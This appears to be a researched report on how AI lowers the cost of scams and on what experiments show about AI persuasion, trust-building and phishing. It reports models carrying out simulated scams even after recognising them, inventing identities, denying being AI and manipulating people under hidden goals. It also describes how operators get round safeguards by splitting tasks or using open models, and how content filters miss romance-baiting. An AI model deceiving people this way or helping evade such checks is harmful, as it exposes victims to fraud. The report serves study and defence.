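Cheaper conversation also makes smaller sums worth pursuing. If a target has a 1% chance of paying, a scammer who spends $100 on each attempt must take more than $10,000 from each victim who pays to profit on average. At $10 per attempt, that threshold falls to $1,000. Existing scams fit this pattern. Spokoyny and colleagues estimate that scams lasting from one message to a few days generally take less than $2,000 per victim, while those that build trust over weeks or months can take tens or hundreds of thousands. Weeks of a human scammer's attention make sense only if the victim might lose a great deal, but an automated operation might give the same attention to somebody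 with a few hundred dollars.

The figures are based on the assumption that automation does not change the chance of success. If targets trust a model less than a human worker, or lose interest sooner, the scammer gains less from automating. But when the cost falls to a tenth, the scammer still gets more for each dollar spent as long as the chance of success stays above a tenth of what it was.

Some filtering remains. Romance-baiters often open with a text that seems to have been sent to the wrong number, or with a comment about a shared interest. Spokoyny and colleagues think that such a message, though not absurd, probably selects for vulnerable people, since those who reply are willing to chat with a stranger. The kill values in Date Bait served a similar purpose later in the process.

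### What a conversation costs

Two studies from late 2026 give costs for automated scam conversations. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) examines a simple online marketplace scam in which a seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, had ten models play the seller in 1,200 simulated chats. The same models played the buyers, who ranged from credulous to guarded.

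The buyer paid in advance in 737 chats, or 61%, usually by the third turn. All the chats cost at most $18 in total, or about 2.5 cents per payment. At 1.5 cents per chat and a fee of $70, a scammer would cover the cost of the model if about 1 buyer in 4,700 paid. Squire did not study the cost of marketplace accounts, listings or payment accounts, so a real scammer would need a larger share of buyers to pay to break even.

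Squire told all the simulated buyers to want the furniture and be willing to pay for delivery, so the 61% does not estimate how many people would fall for the scam. The buyers differed in how much reassurance they needed. In the chats where the model went along with its role as the seller, the three more trusting types of buyer paid between 87% and 92% of the time. The guarded type, who wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found, paid 21% of the time. Some models met this demand by inventing a name or a phone number, which might have slowed down a human scammer working from a script.

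A romance scam takes longer and involves more steps. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tested whether AI agents could carry one out alone, and whether they would cost less than workers in scam centres. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) describes the design. The researchers built an artificial online world with dating, social networking and email services, and gave each of 19 models ten attempts. An attempt counted as complete if the agent emailed a request for a bank transfer with payment details. Human reviewers checked the automatic scoring.

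Agents completed 21 of the 190 attempts, about 11%. All 21 used open-source models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Closed models, which are available only through the company that runs them, generally stopped earlier, and none asked for a transfer. Very small open-source models could not manage the whole sequence. The successful ones were moderate in size, and their completed attempts cost about $0.20 each on average. *Cheap Date?* concludes that such models could cut the cost of a scam by more than 90%. The fall from $100 to $10 in the worked example is a cut of exactly 90%.

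The $0.20 cost should not go straight into the formula, because it comes from simulated targets that were much easier to deal with than real ones. If it did, a gain of $2,000 would justify pursuing anyone with a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying. The researchers had programmed the targets to comply so that they could watch the agents go through every step. Jason's scammer, by contrast, took 12 days to get as far as the trading app and then failed to persuade him to install it. The researchers left longer conversations, less compliant targets, account bans and human-AI teams for later tests.

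The figure also leaves out failed attempts. EconoTimes gives a separate average of about $0.30 per attempt. If that average covers all 190 attempts, the researchers spent about $57 for 21 completed scams, or about $2.70 each. An operator could avoid much of this waste by choosing a model that works and adjusting the set-up to suit it, which the researchers did not do.

The two studies give different impressions of the big companies' safeguards. *Cheap Date?* calls the safety features of leading models robust to romance scams, and no closed model it tested asked for the transfer. In Squire's study, OpenAI's model took the buyer's money in 90 of its 120 chats and one of Anthropic's in 78, although xAI's model refused every time. In 133 chats, a model identified the scam in its reasoning or messages, but the buyer still paid.

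The tasks differed enough to explain this. Squire's instructions never used the word "scam", and the model saw only a short chat about furniture. An agent in *Cheap Date?* had to get from a dating profile to a request for a bank transfer, which probably made the purpose much more obvious. GTG-15001 was closer to Squire's experiment in that each model in the network handled one innocent-looking part of the work. A test in which one agent does everything may therefore overestimate how well safeguards would work against an operator who divides up the task.

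### The costs that remain

A model reduces only the cost of talking to people. Advertising and human workers still cost money, and fraudsters need somewhere to send what they take. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) notes that they commonly use the bank accounts of "mules", unwitting people recruited through job offers, romance scams and similar tricks. Recruiting mules can therefore require a separate persuasion pipeline. An operator who contacts far more people should also expect more complaints to the platform, which may then close the operator's accounts.

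Some scam operators may see little reason to replace their workers with AI, because they pay them badly or hold them captive. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers forced to work in a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and had four days to make each target fall in love. He said that on a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once across dozens of profiles, while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks.

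Koorimannil used software built on American companies' AI models. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month. That is about 1,700 a day, so he could not have given most of them much personal attention.

In a scam centre like this one, AI has already lowered labour costs by letting each worker deal with many more people. An automated pipeline that costs 90% less than workers who type every message themselves would therefore save his bosses much less than 90%. It would matter more to a newcomer with no compound, guards or staff, who could now start a romance scam with a downloaded model and some advertising.

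Cheaper conversation also weakens scambaiting, in which people pretend to be victims to waste scammers' time and collect information about them. In Herley's terms, scambaiters are the worst kind of target because they look promising but never pay. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* expects an arms race in which defenders use AI agents to play victims and scammers use their own agents to screen them out. A decoy can waste a human scammer's afternoon, but occupying a model for the same time may cost the operator only a few cents, so defenders would need far more decoys to do the same damage.

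## How far AI messages change beliefs, and whether personalization helps

The worked example of scam profits assumed that a target is as likely to give in to a model as to a human worker. Researchers can't test this by defrauding people, but they can measure how far a conversation with a model changes people's beliefs, usually about politics, and sometimes what they do with a small amount of money.

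### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Some then talk to a model instructed to persuade them, while a control group chats about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. If the first group then averages 52 and the control group 42, the effect is 10 percentage points. The control group matters because some people give a different answer the second time whatever happens in between.

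A 10-point effect may mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. It does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. To measure whether the effect lasts, researchers ask the same question again weeks or months later. To see whether a new opinion affects behaviour, they offer participants a choice that involves giving something up, such as part of their payment for taking part.

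Asking people whether a message is persuasive is easier than measuring whether it changes their attitude, but it tells researchers less. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that people can come to like a message more without changing their attitude. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, show how much the two measures can differ. They used old posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Three older models wrote new replies to the posts. In 83% of comparisons, paid raters thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind than a human one. But the human replies had already earned deltas, and the posters never saw the models' replies.

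### Many claims, some of them false

The largest experiments so far are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The preprint lists 76,977 participants, but that count is best treated as approximate because *Science*, which published the final paper, corrected the sample size in February 2026.

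Across conditions, people's views shifted by an average of 9.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for what made some models more persuasive than others:

- **Size.** Ten times as much computing in training added about 1.6 points.
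- **Later training.** Two versions of GPT-4o, probably of equal size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.
- **Choosing between replies.** The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would change someone's mind most, and sent that one. This added 2.3 points for open-source models.
- **Instructions.** A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could.

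Choosing between replies raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model of the time. An operator may therefore not need the best available model, or permission from the company that runs it.

Most of these gains coincided with an increase in the number of factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Techniques that psychologists have studied in human persuaders did worse. For example, telling the model to appeal to the other person's moral values was less effective than simply telling it to persuade.

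The extra claims were less reliable. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate, but accuracy for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts. The researchers estimated that combining every feature that increased persuasion would move people 15.9 points, with about 30% of the claims inaccurate.

False claims do not seem to be more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told a model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims probably runs out of good ones. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

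In a companion study in Nature by Hause Lin and colleagues, brief chats moved voters in the United States, Canada and Poland towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News. This happened even shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, when pro-Trump chatbots talked to Harris voters and pro-Harris chatbots talked to Trump voters. The models again relied on large numbers of claims. In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), Rand told AIhub that accurate claims can also mislead by leaving things out.

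In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai add that the models spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when told to be truthful. Unlike the targets of a covert campaign, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

Evidence lets people judge an argument rationally only if they have some way to tell good claims from bad. Participants in a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, mostly could not do this. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied.

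### AI against expert human persuaders

The same 2026 study compared newer models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the models did clearly better.

The researchers then tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI. They coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. They also made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater.

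| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI restricted to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

Restricting the AI removed its lead over the coached debaters. It also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and people found it more human. A persona that instantly sends 300 words of statistics is hard to mistake for an admirer or a friend, so an operator simulating personal contact has to give up much of the length and speed that made AI so persuasive here. The restricted AI is still about as persuasive as a coached debater, costs far less, and can hold any number of conversations.

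AI also did better at persuading people to donate money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, while a conversation with AI raised it by about 21 pence. This result could not be assumed from AI's effects on attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found that those effects can be unrelated to AI's effects on behaviour.

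Most of the change in attitudes wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. This fading is a serious limitation for a political campaign, but it protects the target of a scam much less, because the scammer needs the belief to last only until the target pays.

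### The dispute over personalization

Personalization means changing a message to fit what is known or inferred about its recipient. Researchers disagree about how much it adds to persuasion.

An influential early study found that personalization helps. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's psychological profiles and political outlook. In one experiment, people rated political messages that matched their ideology as more persuasive and were willing to donate more to the politicians who used them. The difference in donations was modest. For each standard deviation of liberalism (roughly the gap between an average participant and a fairly liberal one), participants were willing to give an extra $2 out of $100 to a politician who used liberal rather than conservative messages.

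Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2024) found that a model was also more persuasive in live debates when it could use personal information about its opponent.

Later, larger experiments found much smaller benefits from personalization. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested three methods. They gave the model a participant's opening opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, and used those details to choose between candidate replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the effect of a typical conversation, and no method added more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that messages customized to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

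Part of the disagreement is about what counts as personalization. *Tailored to you* (2026) explains that Hackenburg and colleagues used demographic details and people's existing attitudes, whereas Matz and colleagues matched messages to psychological profiles. Knowing that someone is 45 and votes Labour may not help much in choosing an argument for a new railway that would appeal to them. It might help more to know that they are anxious or outgoing, at least when the message is a phone advert.

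The choice of baseline can matter even more. Suppose a generic message moves people 6 points, a message matched to them moves them 7, and a mismatched message, written for the opposite sort of person, moves them 4. The gain from matching is 3 points when measured against the mismatched message but only 1 point when measured against the generic one. The donation result above compares liberal with conservative messages, so some of the difference may come from mismatched messages putting people off.

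An operator deciding whether to pay for personal data needs to know whether tailored messages persuade better than a good generic one. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) recommends that experiments always include a non-personalized assistant. In that study, people were more likely to be persuaded by an AI assistant than by an expert, even without personalization. The paper also recommends measuring people's decisions, because the features that changed how persuasive the assistant was did not detectably change how much people relied on it.

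Message length may also explain some of the difference. A short advert has room for one theme, so it matters a lot whether that theme suits the reader. A long conversation can cover a dozen arguments, and one of them is likely to suit almost anyone. The person's replies also reveal a good deal, so a model that starts with no information can soon adapt, which makes even the "generic" condition somewhat personalized. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from customizing messages either.

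Based on the larger studies, personalizing arguments is unlikely to make a general-purpose model much more persuasive on political questions. These studies don't show whether detailed psychological profiles would help more, or whether personalization works better for products than for policies.

They also provide little evidence about the effect of personal details in templates, which mainly make a message seem written by someone who took an interest in the recipient. An experiment cannot detect that effect if participants know they are arguing with a chatbot.

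### Personalized advertisements on Meta

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested personalization in advertising on Meta's platforms rather than in a survey. They used three models from 2024 to write adverts for a newspaper travel article. The adverts were aimed at women, men, adults aged 18 to 24 and adults over 55, all in the UK. Some versions adapted the tone to the audience, some added a theme such as nostalgia for older readers, and some highlighted parts of the article that the audience might like. The researchers compared these with a general advert and a picture with no text.

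None of the three kinds of personalization reliably increased engagement (likes, shares, comments and saves). Adapting the tone reduced engagement among older adults. Of those who saw the adapted advert, 14% responded, compared with 19% for the general version.

Meta's test divided the audience between the adverts, but within each part an algorithm showed the advert to the people it predicted would respond, so the test was not a true randomized experiment. An advert might do well because of its wording or because the algorithm showed it to more responsive people. Engagement also differs from persuasion, since someone can share an article without changing their mind.

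The researchers showed the same adverts to 800 people in a survey. Men, women and young adults all preferred the general version, although it had done no better than the others on Meta. Older adults thought people like them would prefer the version with the adapted tone, which had reduced engagement. These mismatches are another reason to distrust studies that only ask people which message they find appealing.

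Personalized wording had a clearer effect on who saw the advert. With no audience specified, men made up 63% of the people Meta reached with the picture alone. Text in a tone meant for women lowered this to 54%, but text in a tone meant for older adults cut older adults' share of the audience from 14% to 8%. Both results concern one article on one company's platforms. They suggest that wording can influence a campaign's distribution, which OpenAI considers very important to scams, but not always in the direction the advertiser wants.

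### Hidden goals and manipulative tactics

Most of these experiments measure persuasion of any kind, honest or not. Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation specifically, in nine experiments with 10,101 people. In each of the UK, the US and India, they ran one experiment on public policy, one on investment and one on health supplements.

A third of the participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour a risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive them or invent information. The control group turned over cards with text that was as one-sided as the model. The experiments therefore measure how much a conversation adds to the effect of reading one-sided text, and would show a larger effect if the control group had read nothing.

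The table gives the share of people who switched from the opposing side to the one the cards or the model favoured, calculated from the published counts and odds ratios.

| Subject | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal with manipulative tactics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Conversation made the most difference to investment decisions, perhaps because people could ask about details they did not understand. After a conversation in which the model used manipulative tactics, 62% staked some of their own money, from a small bonus, on their chosen investments, compared with 52% after reading the cards. On public policy, 40% agreed to sign a petition supporting the position the model promoted, compared with 34% in the control group, but donations did not rise significantly.

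The weaker results for health may be due as much to the cards as to the model. The health cards quoted reviews from supposed users and changed more minds than the cards on the other subjects. Participants also found the model repetitive on health, which the researchers attributed partly to its safety training.

Indian participants responded to the tasks differently from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to commit to an action on health and policy, but less likely to become more confident in their original view. Because these comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, they don't show that AI is better at manipulating people in one country than in another.

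The rate at which a model used manipulative tactics (propensity) was a poor guide to how much it changed what people believed or did (efficacy). In the policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues used another model to look for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency and encouraging people to doubt those around them. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal, yet the two versions changed people's views on policy about equally often.

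There are several possible reasons for this:

- Some tactics may backfire. People changed their minds less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those that disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on other sources of information.
- The model may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. The researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, so they cannot tell this apart from backfiring.
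- Ordinary arguments may have done most of the work in both versions, as the experiments on factual claims would suggest.
- The count of tactics is imprecise. The model that did the counting agreed with experts on clear examples about 95% of the time, but with human raters on difficult ones only 57% of the time.

The two versions did not always have the same effect. On health, the version with manipulative tactics got more people to switch, and on investment it was better at strengthening views that people already held. But the two policy chatbots had about the same effect on people, even though a safety test that only counted tactics would have rated one more than three times as bad as the other. A developer could also remove most of the fear and guilt from a model's replies without reducing its influence on voters.

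### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part in research, but researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI accounts to post more than 1,000 comments on ChangeMyView without telling its users or moderators, although the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

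Some of the comments came from invented personas who claimed relevant experience, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, a model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and the reply took these guesses into account.

In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. Personalized comments succeeded about 18% of the time and generic ones about 17%, so the forum results offer little evidence that personalization helps.

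These rates are weaker evidence than they look. The human figure includes everyone who commented, even those who made little effort, and the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI replies. People who post on ChangeMyView have asked others to change their minds, and they lose nothing by awarding a delta. The results also do not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the false life stories. A reader who gives extra weight to an opinion on sexual violence because the writer claims to be a rape survivor is responding sensibly, even though the claim is false.

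The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. They objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent, on a forum where users came to talk honestly with other people. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm and that asking for consent would have made the experiment impossible. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

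The argument about consent is weaker now that other researchers have found ways to study similar questions. Dönmez and Falenska used archived posts from the same forum and never contacted the people who wrote them. Akbulut and colleagues hid the model's goal from participants, but told them about it afterwards and tested whether they had understood. Neither method reproduces a stranger's unprompted comment on a public forum. But the Zurich experiment did not produce a clean measurement either, and it put people at risk without their consent.

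### From paid participants to the targets of fraud

Studies that pay people to discuss a policy guarantee the model an attentive audience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that guarantee by recruiting 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some people's chatbots looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

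Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up the policy. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen it mention the policy. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics, but 40% of the group never saw a mention. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, their opinions moved by an average of about 0.06 standard deviations.

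Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. This conclusion applies only partly to fraud. Their chatbot could discuss its subject only when the subject came up, while a persona on a dating app chooses the subject and can return to it every day. In both cases, it is hard to get people to talk at all, and scammers deal with this by advertising to lonely people or by writing to so many strangers that some reply.

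The experiments also differ from fraud in ways whose combined effect is hard to judge. A participant who loses a £1 bonus has lost very little, and people may be much more careful with their savings. But participants also have no reason to be in love with the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that a message can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. Romance-baiting scammers spend weeks building such a relationship. Experiments that let people build up trust in a hidden AI over a week come closer to this than a debate about policy does.

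Average effects are also the wrong measure for most scams. A political campaign needs to influence many people slightly, so a covert effort that wins over 1 voter in 100 may not be worth running. A scam can be profitable even if fewer than 1 target in 100 falls for it, as the worked example of scam profits showed, provided that conversations are cheap and each victim pays enough. In an experiment on a few thousand people, such a scam could have almost no average effect even if it ruined several of them.

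## Trust and compliance in conversations with hidden AI

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure whether people agree with a claim. Scammers depend more on trust, which is a willingness to rely on a person. Someone who comes to favour a new railway after talking to a stranger has no reason to lend that stranger money. But people who trust a friend will often do what the friend asks without weighing the request, because the friend's asking seems reason enough.

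Trust carries over to later requests, whereas a persuader has to win agreement for each claim separately. An operator can build trust for weeks in conversations about food and family before mentioning an investment.

Relying on friends is usually sensible, because nobody has time to check everything and a record of kindness and honesty is good evidence about a person. In a scam, the operator has faked that record. The economists Xieyu Yin and Fenghua Wen write that "[t]rust can attract fraud when it delays verification" in a paper on markets quoted in SmarterArticles' *Romance Fraud Targets Gen Z* (2026).

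A target can trust a scammer and still be wary of his requests. One romance-baiting victim told Gressel and colleagues that they had long refused to invest because it seemed risky. The scammer praised this caution and apologised for causing any discomfort. He then asked for help managing his own account and spoke of their future as a couple, and the victim "fell into the trap gradually".

### What the insiders described

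Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. The insiders were 115 low-level scammers and 30 people in more senior roles, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and other contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of how scam compounds work than of how common each practice is.

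Most of the insiders (127 of 145) described systematic handovers between staff, such as from worker to manager before the scammers take the money. To the target, it still seems to be the same friend. In one division, 87% of staff do the scripted conversation of the early stages, but the share may differ elsewhere.

From late 2024, the interviews also covered AI, and all 34 insiders interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers routinely used it to polish their wording, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious trials, such as one worker using a model to answer several targets at once. None reported that AI handled the whole trust-building stage, and insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper.

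### A week with two partners

Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could build trust without human help. They recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes each per day for seven days. One partner was a university employee and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers believed both were people.

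Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' manuals, but kept the conversation platonic. The agent had a persona with a job, a family and hobbies. It kept summaries of earlier days, waited before replying and sometimes wrote first. On the fourth day, the persona claimed to be ill to draw sympathy.

Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished and then rated each partner on scales from 1 to 5. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports an average rating of 3.78 for the AI and 3.31 for the human. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007).

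The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner (p = 0.004), and on feeling connected (p = 0.020). It was less certain on reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise (p = 0.076). Participants also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one called the conversations "almost addictive".

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four).

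Greenberg reports that only one participant decided without prompting that a partner was an AI. Others had doubts but accepted the agent's denials. Participants also accepted simple excuses when it forgot someone's name or introduced itself a second time. But once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it.

Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Choosing between two partners may also be much easier than suspecting one of them unprompted. Either way, the clues were there during the week, but people had no reason to look for them.

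### Which conclusions survive

The compliance result is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test of it. The same people received both requests, so the strength of the result depends on how many agreed to both, which the researchers also do not report. Under McNemar's test, which is standard for paired answers, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI. If only three did, the figure is 7%, and if none did, it is 18%.

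The two requests also differed, so that participants would not notice a pattern. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked for a review of a productivity app that the persona claimed to have helped improve. Some people who would not have bothered with a game may have installed the productivity app as a favour to a friend.

The human partners had six hours of training, whereas workers in scam compounds may have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better.

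Other features of the trial make it a poor guide to how many people would fall for a scam:

- The participants received a small payment and had instructions to chat every day. Most targets of a scam can ignore the first message, and many do.
- Both partners introduced themselves as members of the study team, so participants may have trusted them partly because they trusted the university. Some may have thought that installing the app was part of the study.
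- The app cost nothing. Someone who would install it for a new friend might still refuse to send that friend $50.
- The chats were platonic. Romance might have deepened the trust or made people more suspicious.

The trial also does not show that trust caused the compliance, because the researchers do not report whether people who trusted the AI more were more likely to install its app.

The best-supported result is that an AI agent can pass as a person for a week among people who don't expect an AI. These people trusted it at least as much as a briefly trained human, and some did what it asked. The trial does not show that AI is better than professional scammers, and the 46% is not an estimate of how many people would lose money.

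The trial took place in early 2025. In mid-2026, according to Greenberg, the researchers tested whether newer models would still deny being AI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted being AI. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted it when the other person called the deception unethical. When simply asked, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of conversations and Claude never did.

Anthropic told Greenberg that Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the request for money, rather than just the weeks of friendly conversation before it. Operators can also avoid the big companies' safeguards by using the mid-sized open-source models that *Cheap Date?* found could still be misused.

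### Why content filters missed the conversations

Gressel and colleagues also tested three filters that developers use to screen messages. They had a model write 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues, and three experts on these scams checked a 40% sample. The dialogues covered first contact and trust-building, and stopped before any request for money.

| Dialogues | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
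|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% flagged | 18.8% flagged | 1.6% flagged |
| Tax scams | 97.6% flagged | 0% flagged | 0% flagged |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% flagged | 0% flagged | 0% flagged |

The researchers read the flagged romance-baiting dialogues and judged every flag a false alarm, so they put the true detection rate at zero. In one dialogue, OpenAI's filter mistook an affectionate, teasing message for harassment.

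The OpenAI and Google filters mainly look for abusive language, so it is unsurprising that they missed fraud of every kind. Llama Guard's result is more informative because that filter caught most of the other scams, which contained threats or suspicious payments. A message asking whether someone has had lunch is harmless in itself, and a filter that reads one message at a time cannot detect that the friendship is part of a scam.

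### Phishing before 2025

A phishing email can succeed without weeks of building trust, because the recipient only has to believe briefly that the sender is genuine and click on a link. Researchers can measure compliance safely by sending links that lead to an explanation of the study, so phishing experiments provide much more data on it than conversation trials do.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports an early and still widely quoted trial of spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but did not know that the study was about phishing.

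Ordinary spam, the control, got 12% of recipients to click. Emails by human experts and AI-written emails each got 54%, and AI-written emails that a person could correct got 56%. Each group had only about 25 people, so one person's click changed a rate by about four percentage points.

The human experts sent everyone in their group the same email, an invitation to join a research project. Its click rate was as high as that of AI emails based on research into each recipient. About 40% of the people in the AI groups who explained their reaction said the personal details had increased their trust, but the click rates do not show that these details made a difference.

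The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates, so it should not be counted as new evidence. A review, *SoK* (2025), cites industry figures of up to 54% for AI-enabled phishing and roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. These figures match the results of the 101-person trial and may come from it, so they may not be independent confirmation.

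### Older volunteers and university staff

In 2025, Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older people in California, who had volunteered for a study of email behaviour. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 of them (11%) clicked on a link. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 of the 268 emails sent (about 4%) led to a click. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* adds that four of the nine different emails tested drew no clicks.

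No group received human-written emails, so the test shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people but not that it works better than human-written phishing. The click rate was lower than in the 2024 trial, but the emails and recruitment differed too much to conclude that older people are harder to fool.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger field trial with the controls that this test lacked. They sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. They report that 10.0% clicked on personalized AI-written emails, compared with 3.7% for a generic AI-written email and 4.1% for a generic human-written one.

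That comparison is not quite fair, because only staff with public information online could receive personalized emails, and most of the generic emails went to staff without any, who clicked less often. For a better comparison, Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to a random sample of the staff with public information. The rates below are shares of the emails delivered, while the published 10.0% is a share of those sent.

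| Email to staff with public information | Delivered | Clicked | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Generic, human-written | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Generic, AI-written | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Personalized, AI-written | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized, human-written | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

On this comparison, the personalized AI emails did slightly less than twice as well as the two generic ones combined (5.9%). Some of the remaining gap may be due to subject matter, since the personalized emails were about things like conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones were a password reset and a staff survey.

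A senior security researcher spent about seven minutes on each personalized phishing email and got more than twice the AI's click rate. The AI emails cost about three cents each but came from small open-source models, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of 2026. The staff also knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates.

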